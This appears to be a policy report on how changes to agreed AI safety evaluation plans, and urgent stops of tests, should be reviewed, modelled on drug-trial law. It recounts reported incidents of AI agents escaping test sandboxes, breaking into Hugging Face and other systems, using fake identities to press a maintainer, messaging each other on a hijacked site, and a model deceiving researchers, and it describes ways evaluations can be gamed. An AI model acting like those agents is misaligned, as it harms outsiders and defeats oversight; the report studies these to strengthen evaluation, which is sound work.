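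"Results" should therefore include pilots, partial runs and tests of nearly finished versions of the model. The developer should list them all when it proposes a change. If it can't say which results its staff have seen, reviewers should assume the staff have seen all of them.

A change made after the results are known should get extra scrutiny, on top of what its size already calls for. Dropping the main test, for example, is a large change even if nobody has run it yet.

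Two other adjustments would fix problems in the EU definition. Reviewers should compare each change with the last version they agreed to, so that a developer can't weaken a plan in small steps. A change that can only make the plan stricter should require notice but not approval, because an extra AI test usually takes only the developer's time and money, whereas an extra safety test in a drug trial might itself hurt someone.

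### Existing proposals

No published scheme appears to sort changes to an agreed AI evaluation plan by what must happen before they take effect. The nearest proposals mostly concern disclosure, or changes to the model rather than to its tests.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help make chemical or biological weapons. A developer should state whether it ran the test before or after choosing the scores that would indicate danger. To meet the standard fully, it should also state whether it registered its interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. It can change the interpretation later if it acknowledges the change. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), covers which departures from a plan are allowed and how testers dated and justified the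 ones they made. Neither proposal gives anyone the power to refuse a change.

Research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, has been slow to address how to keep them current. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) called for research on when and how developers should update them after release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the literature on alignment safety cases for still leaving out upkeep over a system's lifetime. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), however, describes a safety case that developers keep up to date, with dated evidence traceable to earlier versions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends naming the events that require a reassessment, such as a model update or a wider release, and the conditions under which the case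 stops being valid.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) contains the proposal closest to trial law. Each safety certificate would specify what counts as a material change, and after such a change the certificate would be flagged or downgraded pending review. The developer could still make the change, but couldn't keep using the old certificate as if it were unaffected.

Researchers who preregister their AI experiments, committing to a plan before they collect data, have worked out some practical ways to report changes. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes larger deviations in the paper itself and leaves small ones to a dated register, available on request. *When the harness decides success* (2026) has a table of every change to the plan, including corrections the researchers made to the analysis after reading the results. The table gives a dated record of each change and its effect.

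*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) provides the strictest example. In the last of four preregistered studies, Xu and Chen failed to commit a set of digital fingerprints before an important stage of the experiment. They still published the results but labelled all of them as descriptive, so none counts as a confirmed finding. AI reviewers could adopt a similar penalty. A developer that made an unapproved change could publish the result but not use it to show that a model was safe to release.

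Developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models, document some changes. In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI described its standard test for disallowed content as nearly saturated, meaning that recent models scored almost perfectly and the test no longer revealed much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a harder test based on conversations with real users. It also notes that the scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. According to McCaslin and colleagues, OpenAI also turned a public multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge into an open-ended one for its o3 model, to make it harder and more realistic.

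All of these could well be improvements, but they are changes from one model to the next, or from a public test to a private version. To find out whether a developer changed its tests while evaluating a single model, a reader would need a plan dated before testing began.

### Ten changes and their treatment

The sorting below is this report's own analysis, and no regulator has adopted it. It assumes that a decision about the model depends on the test in question.

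"Approval", "notice" and "record" mean the same as in drug trials, except that reviewers can respond to any notice by demanding a full application and can read the log of recorded changes. "Compare" means the developer scores the test with and without the change and reports both scores. If the two scores lead to different decisions, the change needs approval. Otherwise, notice is enough.

| Change | Before anyone has seen results | After somebody has seen results |
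|---|---|---|
| Move a threshold | Approval to raise it, notice to lower it | The same |
| Drop a test | Approval | Approval, with any results reported |
| Add a test | Notice, if the existing tests count as before | The same |
| Replace leaked questions | Notice if the plan has rules for writing new ones, otherwise approval | Compare if the plan has such rules, otherwise approval |
| Fix a software fault | Notice | Compare |
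| Change the grader | Notice for a correction, approval for a replacement | Compare for a correction, approval for a replacement |
| Cut elicitation effort | Approval | Approval |
| Test a different model version | Approval, unless the plan allows that version | Approval |
| Change staff or dates | Record, or approval if it reduces independence or the time to consider results | The same |
| Correct wording | Record, if no rule changes and neither the model nor the grader reads the words | The same |

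**Thresholds.** Raising a threshold doesn't change a model's score, but it lets a more capable model through without added safeguards. There can be good reasons to raise one, but they can arise just when the developer is most tempted to weaken the plan. In an example protocol for testing whether models can cause harm on their own, METR (2024) recommended starting with cautious thresholds. If a model crossed one, the right response would often be to pause and build better tests. METR also warned that the developer would then be under pressure to design tests that gave the result it wanted, and called for independent experts to scrutinise them.

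Lowering a threshold carries much less risk. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets the company adjust its alert thresholds if rapid progress leaves its safety margin inadequate. Delaying that kind of change for a review wouldn't make sense.

**Dropping tests.** Dropping a test removes a way of discovering danger, so a developer should need approval to do it, even if the test has become impossible to run. Reviewers can then help decide what should replace the test.

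Adding a test can weaken a plan that averages its results. Suppose a model scores 60 on one test and 50 on another, and the plan requires safeguards if the average is 50 or more. The average is 55, so the developer must add them. If the developer adds a third test on which the model scores 20, the average falls to about 43 and the plan no longer requires safeguards. The developer should be free to add the test only if the first two still trigger the same decision.

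If a test's questions and answers leak into a model's training data, the model's score will be too high. In a test for dangerous abilities, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer therefore has a strong reason to search for leaks if its model scored just above the threshold, but none if it scored just below. The plan should require the same search in both cases.

New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones. One way to check is to give both sets to an older model whose training ended before the leak. The plan can specify this check in advance, along with who will write the questions. Evaluators also have to consider what else was in the model's training data. Angulo and colleagues point out that keeping questions private prevents only one of five kinds of contamination. A model may have been trained on the published articles that the questions came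 from, or on thousands of questions built on the same pattern. Replacing leaked questions with new ones from the same articles would not fix contamination from the articles themselves.

**Software faults.** A fault can distort a score unnoticed, and running the test again may not reveal it. In Xu and Chen's study, a small model seemed to get better at answering questions about ageing, and the improvement held on a second set of questions. Later checks showed that the software had been sending the model the correct answer along with each question. Repeating the test couldn't expose this because the repeat used the same software. When Xu and Chen introduced faults deliberately, a repeat reproduced the distortion in 9 of the 20 cases they could assess.

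A developer should therefore fix faults quickly, and before the results are in, it only needs to give notice of the fix. Afterwards, it may be unclear whether something was a fault. In *When the harness decides success*, three runs ended early because the model used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty summary four times in a row. This could count as a fault in the set-up, because the allowance was too small, or as the model's failure to manage its allowance. If the developer reports the score under both readings, reviewers can see whether the difference matters.

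**Graders.** Many AI tests use another model to mark the answers. McCaslin and colleagues note that such graders have given higher marks to models from their own family, so replacing an outside grader with the developer's own model could shift every score. A plan can set rules for some changes in advance. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, registered a rule for revising one grader's instructions if that grader agreed too rarely with doctors. The researchers never ran the check, but their table of planned and actual methods discloses this, so readers can take it into account.

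**Elicitation.** Cutting elicitation effort should always need approval, because it can lower a score to far below the threshold, as in the earlier example with one attempt instead of ten. Outsiders would rarely notice such a cut, because only 13 percent of the documents Angulo and colleagues examined reported how much effort testers made. METR also thinks active elicitation makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to fail particular tasks while keeping the underlying ability, so reducing it would make this kind of cheating easier.

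Increasing the effort put into an evaluation usually makes it stricter, so the change needs only notice unless the decision depends on a comparison. *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, from Inspect Evals, a shared collection of more than 200 AI tests, gives the example of a longer time limit on a machine-learning test. If a new model gets the longer limit and an old model had the shorter one, the extra time could explain some or all of the difference in their results. Testers can rerun the old model under the new limit or keep the old limit for both.

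**Model versions.** Developers often keep training a model while evaluators are testing it, so the tested version may not be the one that people use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was unable to verify how effective the final configuration of GPT-5.5 was. An evaluation plan can't always name the exact version in advance, but it can describe which versions qualify. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this for models that didn't exist yet. In March 2026, it committed to testing mid-tier conversational models that four companies would release later, excluding "mini" versions. The first eligible model provided the main result. A developer's plan could similarly require a test of the final release candidate, with and without its safeguards.

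Most changes to staff, dates and wording need only a record. If one technician replaces another, or a test runs on Thursday instead of Tuesday, the result should be the same. Replacing independent graders with employees needs more than a record. So does moving the test from two weeks before the release to the day before, because nobody would have time to think about the results.

Correcting a spelling mistake in the plan's introduction doesn't affect the evaluation, but changing a prompt might, because models can react strongly to small changes in wording. The *IatroBench* researchers planned to give the models no general instructions, then added "You are a helpful AI assistant." That may have made little difference, but a developer shouldn't treat the text of a prompt as a matter of style.

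### Four corrected answers

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the plan requires extra safeguards if a model solves 50 or more. The model solves 48, so the developer can release it without the extra safeguards. Then an engineer finds a fault in the grader, which has been rejecting correct answers in unexpected units, such as milligrams instead of grams. The engineer fixes it by changing one line of code, and four failures become passes, which raises the score to 52 and means the model now needs the safeguards.

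This change reverses the decision, even though it sounds about as minor as a change can be. It affects one line of code and four answers, and nobody disputes that the old grader was wrong.

A change's label can hide its effect on results. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* requires a new version number for any bug fix that affects results and any change to the scoring, so that users know old and new scores may not be comparable. Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, which covers the whole software package, a fix to a scorer is only a "patch", the lowest of three levels. The difference is reasonable, because the package number shows programmers whether their own code might stop working, and a corrected scorer won't normally break it. But a developer that used the package's labels to sort changes to its evaluation plan would put a scorer fix in the lowest class, even if the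 fix reversed a decision.

Someone might also dismiss the correction as statistical noise. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary through chance, is

√(100 × 0.48 × 0.52) ≈ 5 tasks,

if the tasks are independent. Inspect Evals advises users to treat differences within about two standard errors as noise, which here would mean about ten tasks. Four is well within that.

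But that advice is for comparing separate runs, where luck can favour one of them. Here both graders scored the same answers, and the scores of 48 and 52 differ only because the old grader marked four correct answers as wrong.

A different problem is that the standard error is too large to tell from either score whether the model's underlying ability is above the threshold. The 95 percent confidence interval, the usual range of plausible values, runs from about 38 to 58 for a score of 48, and from about 42 to 62 for a score of 52. A model with exactly a 50 percent chance of solving each task would score 48 or less about 38 percent of the time.

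METR's protocol has a sensible rule for this. If the developer needs to be 95 percent confident that a model is below the threshold, but the confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer must either rerun all the tasks, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. Under that rule, a score of 48 would not have cleared the model, and the fault in the grader would not have affected the decision.

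Corrections can still change the decision under a wider safety margin, because any rule with a cut-off has some scores at which a small correction matters. With 100 tasks, a model would need a score of 40 or less for the whole interval to fall below 50. The same four corrections would then reverse the decision for a model that first scored from 37 to 40.

So the developer should score the saved answers with both graders, report both scores, and seek approval if they lead to different decisions. This takes little extra work, because the developer doesn't have to rerun the test. The stricter result should apply while reviewers consider the correction. In this example, the developer adds the safeguards at once. If the correction had lowered the score from 52 to 48, the safeguards would stay until the reviewers agreed to the new grader.

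The report should also compare the newest grader with the one in the agreed plan. Suppose three corrections lower a score from 56 to 53, then to 51, and finally to 49. Only the last correction takes the score below the threshold, and it changes just two answers. Reviewers should see the full seven-point fall and examine all three corrections.

How the developer found the fault also matters. Suppose a model scores 52 out of 100 and the developer, unhappy with the result, rereads only the 52 successful answers. It finds four that the grader shouldn't have accepted, so the score falls to 48. Nobody rereads the 48 failures, which include four correct answers. Each correction was right, but the new score is misleading because checking all 100 answers would have left it at 52.

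Under METR's protocol, evaluators should read the runs in which a model did not get full marks and check whether the test was at fault. This search is also one-sided, but it is cautious because it can only uncover ability that the test missed. A developer that wants to correct a score downwards should have to check passes and failures in the same way, preferably with checkers who don't know which answers passed.

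### Would approval take too long?

AI companies release models much faster than drug companies finish trials. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.6 system card 9 July 2026 and published another for an update to the same family in August. The EU's ordinary 49-day review of a change to a drug trial could take longer than the time between those two cards. A review that ends after the next model is released would be nearly useless, and developers would have good reason to ignore the review system.

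But most of the changes in the table don't need approval, and the ones that do can have a much shorter review. A reviewer who has the saved answers and both graders can quickly redo a disputed scoring. The question is also narrower than in a drug trial, where a new dose may require evidence from toxicology, manufacturing and earlier patients. In the UK's pilot of its faster route for drug trials, reviews took seven days on average. A few working days seems a realistic target for reviewing a change to one AI test if the reviewers already know the plan.

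Much of the review can also happen before the model exists. Vaccaro recommends staged plans, in which researchers state in advance what they will do if a pilot shows that a test is too easy or too hard. For example, they might plan to switch to harder questions from a reserve set if a model gets more than 90 percent of the answers right. An AI developer and its reviewers could agree on such rules for a family of models, and the developer could then apply them without another review.

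While the developer waits, it can still release the model with the safeguards that the stricter result requires. The delay only stops it from releasing the model without them.

If a fault ruins the most important test two days before a release, and fixing it requires a new run, the release could still be delayed. That would hurt the company and people who would benefit from the model. But METR designed its protocol to take around a month and cost a few million dollars, so a few more days to make sure the result is meaningful would add little. McCaslin and colleagues point to past releases where safety teams had only hours or days to consider their results, which suggests that the release schedule was the problem.

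Short deadlines also require reviewers who are available at short notice. If a change would weaken the plan, a reviewer's silence shouldn't count as approval. An understaffed reviewer could then block the change by failing to answer, so the plan should name a second reviewer who takes over if the first misses the deadline.

### Would developers choose the easier class?

Developers would classify their own changes first, as trial sponsors do, and they have a lot to gain from calling a change minor. They can also break the rules more easily than sponsors can. A developer can try twenty versions of a test and submit only the one that suits it, while a sponsor would need a new set of patients for each version of a trial.

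Vaccaro quotes the economists Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro disagrees, because when experiments are this cheap to repeat, something other than expense has to discourage people from searching for the answer they want. The proposed template requires researchers to disclose how many versions they tried beforehand. They can lie about this, but making a false statement on a dated record is riskier than leaving the information out.

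The comparison rule also leaves less room for judgement than the word "substantial". Two people can disagree about whether a corrected grader is a substantial change, but they can check whether 48 and 52 fall on different sides of 50. Changes that can't be tested on saved answers, such as a new model version, still require judgement, and the table requires approval for most of them.

Reviewers then need a way to check, but outsiders can currently verify very little. Reuel and colleagues examined more than 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of model-test pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. The differences could have innocent causes, such as different prompts, but they show how much a score can depend on choices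 that readers don't see.

A developer should therefore give reviewers its full log of changes, including those it only recorded, along with the saved answers and a list of every run. Reviewers could pick some of the recorded changes at random and score the saved answers with and without each one. This is a big advantage over drug trials, where researchers can't go back and see how the same patients would have done on the old dose. Evaluators who already work in a developer's offices would be well placed to compare the list of runs with the company's computer records.

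None of this would stop a developer determined to deceive its reviewers, for instance by running tests on computers they don't know about, but it would help reviewers catch honest mistakes and make dishonesty harder to explain away.

### What if the test has to stay secret?

Reviewers can't agree with a developer on every detail of a test if the developer mustn't see the questions. A company that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, or could accidentally teach it the answers. To avoid this, METR's protocol uses public tasks to work out how to get the best performance from a model, and private tasks for the test itself.

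The plan can be divided in the same way. The developer and the reviewers would agree on the open part, which would state what the test measures, the number of tasks and attempts, how scoring works, which threshold applies and how testers may replace questions. The sealed part would contain the questions and answers, and only the outside testers would hold it.

Secrecy creates a new risk that testers will change the questions after seeing the results. A tester who distrusted a company might swap in tasks the model was likely to solve, pushing it over the threshold. Safeguards therefore need to protect the developer from testers as well as the public from the developer.

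One safeguard is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even a comma in the file produces a different code, and nobody can work out the questions from a well-designed hash. If the testers publish the hash before the test, the developer can later ask an independent party to confirm that the sealed file still matches it. Reuel and colleagues include hashes of private plans in their checklist.

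A hash shows that a file has changed but not whether the change matters, since a corrected comma and fifty new questions both produce a new hash. Someone who is allowed to see both versions has to compare them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for details that are too dangerous to publish. The developer would give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which would add a statement to the public report. For a sealed test, this body would apply the same table to the testers' changes. It would score the test with the old and new questions, and the change would need its approval if the two scores led to different decisions.

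Secret questions also don't stay secret forever, because a company that runs the model on its own computers may be able to read every question the testers send. Testers will therefore have to replace them regularly, even when nobody has done anything wrong. The open part of the plan needs rules for writing and checking new questions from the start, so that testers only have to give notice of routine replacements.

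## Which changes to AI testing should be made at once and justified later?

If a tester notices that a model is attacking a stranger's computer, even a few days is too long to wait for a review. An agreed evaluation plan therefore needs an exception that lets testers act before review, like the one for urgent safety measures in drug trials. Developers can already stop a test whenever they like, so the exception would be useful for the duties it imposes. Whoever runs the test would have to act on an apparent danger, report what they did and get approval before starting again.

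### Who needs protection?

Most AI tests have no participants, so the people at risk are the model's users, the testers or outsiders. Outsiders are in the worst position because they don't know that a test is going on, whereas a trial participant has read about the risks and has a doctor to call.

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of AI agents' hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions by the agents against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and its investigation has found no resulting harm.

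The exception should protect anyone exposed to the model, because one that covered only participants would have been useless here. It should also cover serious damage to outsiders' computer systems, which trial law never needed to cover because drugs can't break into networks.

### Adapting the conditions

The EU exception for drug trials applies to unexpected events. In an AI test, an event is unexpected if the plan doesn't already include a response to it. A score above a threshold doesn't count, however alarming, because the plan already includes a response. A fault present from the start should count once somebody discovers it.

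The EU also requires a likely serious effect on safety, but the American "apparent" hazard is the better trigger here too. Stopping an AI test is cheap, since testers can usually run it again. Suppose a day's pause costs $20,000 and a break-in at another company would cost that company $5 million. Pausing is worthwhile if it removes a risk of more than

20,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.4 percent.

OpenAI staff faced this decision on 27 June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool alerted them to agents moving through the company's network during an evaluation, and the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop it. Two weeks later, agents in OpenAI's tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A pause in June might not have prevented this, but it would have given somebody time to find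 out what the agents were doing.

OpenAI has since changed its rule. Under *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The researchers in Rennes lacked this habit of pausing when uncertain.

An urgent measure should be limited to reducing people's exposure to the danger. Testers could stop a run, disconnect a machine, limit access to a model or withdraw it. They couldn't use the emergency to choose an easier test or raise a threshold, because neither protects anyone. They should also save the evidence where they can. When OpenAI rebuilt an affected service in early July, it cleared the messages that agents had been leaving for one another, although that wasn't the purpose of the rebuild.

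The Hugging Face case most strongly supports the last condition, approval before resuming. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its hacking evaluations. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access they weren't supposed to have. The break-in at Hugging Face followed on 11 July, and OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July.

An independent reviewer might well have missed the remaining weaknesses, some of which nobody knew about, but would have had reason to ask what else staff had seen. An internal team had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, and the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it doesn't say that anyone outside the company will have to agree.

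Requiring approval to resume after every pause would make testers reluctant to pause. The UK's distinction between a pause and a halt in drug trials would help here too. A tester who finds that an alert was false could resume at once and record the reason, but would need approval to resume if the danger was confirmed.

### Four situations

| Situation | Is it an emergency? | What testers can do at once | What needs approval |
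|---|---|---|---|
| The test environment is less isolated than agreed | Yes | Stop the runs and disconnect the machines | Restarting |
| A test produces dangerous information | Only if the planned precautions are inadequate | Stop the runs and lock away the output | Dropping the test |
| A released model shows a serious hazard that the plan didn't foresee | Yes | Restrict or withdraw the model | Restoring access |
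| Test questions have leaked | No | Nothing beyond the ordinary rules | New questions, unless the plan has rules for writing them |

Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, ran into the first of these in July 2026. Its test environment was meant to be offline but had been set up wrongly. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site. Irregular paused the evaluations, and the affected third parties were notified (OpenAI, 2026).

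Taking the environment offline again restores the agreed setup, so it isn't a change to the plan. Restarting the test should still need approval, because the reviewers accepted it on the understanding that it was isolated and now have reason to doubt that. Deciding what to do with scores from the connected runs can wait for the ordinary procedure, because it concerns the data.

AISI's case was different because the problem was in the environment's design. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It now plans to require a justification each time testers want internet access, and to monitor tests while they run. Both are lasting changes to how it tests. Under an agreed plan, AISI would only have to give notice of the stricter controls, but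 it would need approval to restart testing with internet access.

Dangerous information is harder to classify, because some tests exist to find out whether a model can produce it. If a model writes a workable recipe for a toxin and the testers store it as the plan requires, the test has succeeded and there is no emergency. It becomes an emergency if the recipe has reached people who shouldn't have it, or if it is so much more dangerous than expected that the planned storage isn't secure enough. The testers can then stop the runs and restrict access to the output straight away, but they can't drop the result. A developer could otherwise label its worst scores too dangerous to discuss, so the reviewers, or a government institute with secure facilities, should always receive them.

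The EU Code of Practice, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows a developer to delay publication of an outside evaluator's findings for more than the usual 30 business days in exceptional cases, if disclosing them would materially increase the risk.

When a released model turns out to be dangerous in a way that nobody tested for, the developer can restrict it immediately. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the Code requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and reassess the risks before proceeding. The developer should choose the measure with some care. If an ambulance service uses the model to translate calls, a sudden withdrawal could hurt people, and blocking the dangerous kind of request might be safer.

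OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model that works on its own for long periods, and wrote new tests afterwards. During limited internal use, the model had taken unwanted actions that the existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI based the new tests on these failures, added monitoring and replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

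The pause was an urgent measure, since the plan hadn't foreseen the hazard. The restart is the weak point because OpenAI designed the fix, chose the cases for checking it and decided that it had passed. Replaying a few known failures also gives little evidence about new ones. An outside reviewer could have asked for cases that the fix's developers hadn't seen.

Leaked questions don't justify an emergency change to a test, because they make its scores unreliable without putting anyone in immediate danger. An unreliable score might lead to the release of a dangerous model, but the developer can prevent that by delaying the release, which needs no emergency power. Similarly, the Code requires the developer to update its report on the model if something undermines the validity of an evaluation, but doesn't treat this as a serious incident.

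One event can call for both urgent and non-urgent changes. During the Hugging Face break-in, agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Stopping the agents was urgent, but replacing any test material that had become public could have waited for ordinary review. If the leaked material were dangerous in itself, such as the answers to a test on biological weapons, taking the file offline would also be urgent because it would protect people. Choosing new questions could still wait, since it would not provide that protection.

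### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a summary of *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

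This decision was important but ordinary. OpenAI tested the model before release and withheld it because of the results, which is what such tests are for. The public wasn't using the model, and there is no sign that OpenAI had to change a test to reach the decision. If the same behaviour had first appeared after launch, withdrawing the model would have been an urgent measure.

Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused some internal work on its upcoming Astra model until stronger security controls were in place, after concluding that the model had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability. This pause looks ordinary too, because a threshold exists to trigger that kind of response.

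The label affects what a developer needs to do before releasing a later version. If it held the model back under its plan, it can release a later version that passes the agreed tests. After an emergency, passing those tests may not be enough, because the emergency may have shown that they miss something.

### Can a developer skip a test to release a safety fix?

Suppose a released model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice that harms about 10 people a day. The developer has an updated version that should correct the problem, but the evaluation plan requires a five-day test before any new version is released.

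A drug trial sponsor can add an urgent blood test without first proving that it works. The argument for this is that waiting for proof would harm about 50 of the people the blood test is meant to protect.

The argument against skipping the test is that an updated model is a new product, and retraining to remove one fault can introduce others. If there is a 5 percent chance that the update has a new fault that would harm 2,000 people before anyone noticed, the expected harm is 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 people, twice the expected harm from waiting. At 1 percent, it would be 20 people, and skipping the test would look right. The developer doesn't know which figure is correct, and the test is its best way of finding out. The developer also loses money every day that its product is under suspicion, so it has a reason to be optimistic about the update.

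In most cases, the developer would do better to withdraw the model, return to an older version or block medical questions, and then test the update properly. That reduces the harm sooner than the update would, and avoids the risk of releasing it untested.

I think skipping a test could qualify only when those options would themselves endanger people, as with the ambulance service. Even then, the fix should only restrict the model, for example by filtering certain requests, and the developer should be able to reverse it. The developer should still run the test within days. A retrained model shouldn't qualify, because nobody can be sure that it only reduces exposure.

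The Code contains no express exception for safety fixes. But adding a simple filter probably wouldn't trigger the Code's requirement for a full assessment first, because the filter wouldn't undermine the case for the model's safety.

### How soon must anyone hear about it?

The EU Code and California's SB 53 set deadlines for reporting incidents, while the seven-day limit in EU trial law applies to urgent measures.

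| Rules | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU trial law | The sponsor takes an urgent safety measure | 7 days |
| EU Code | The developer learns of its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | The same, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | The same, for a death | 10 days |
| EU Code | The same, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
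| SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | The developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The Code also requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report later but doesn't require it to.

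Several of these deadlines are shorter than seven days but, more importantly, they run from a serious incident rather than from the urgent measure itself. A drug company that stops a trial just in time still has to report doing so, whereas an AI developer that stops a test just in time may have no serious incident to report. The Code calls this a near miss. A near miss can require the developer to update its report on the model, but the Code sets no separate deadline in days for it, so regulators could hear least about the urgent measures that worked best.

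The rules also have gaps when harm occurs. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local writes. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, judging by the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

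The EU's five-day deadline seems to fit the break-in but may not apply to it, because the AI Act's reporting duty begins once a model is on the market and the model chiefly responsible was never released. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out this gap and describes a second one. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German website and exchanged messages there for two months. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission, which won't say when it received it. It isn't clear that any of the Code's deadlines applied, since nobody has shown any measurable harm.

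Companies have sometimes reported more than they were clearly required to. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its agents on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day. According to Foo (2026), Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them on their July testing incidents before these became public. In Anthropic's incidents, its models had got into the systems of three companies during tests.

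An evaluation plan can close the main gap by counting the reporting deadline from when testers take the urgent measure, whether or not anyone has come to harm. Seven days is reasonable for a written account but too long for a first warning. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it stopped its tests, but told OpenAI about the activity six days later, on 3 August. That would have met a seven-day deadline, but other evaluators could have been testing the same models with the same kind of internet access in the meantime. A telephone call within 24 hours to the reviewers, the model's developer and anyone the testers know to be in danger would give other evaluators a chance to stop too.
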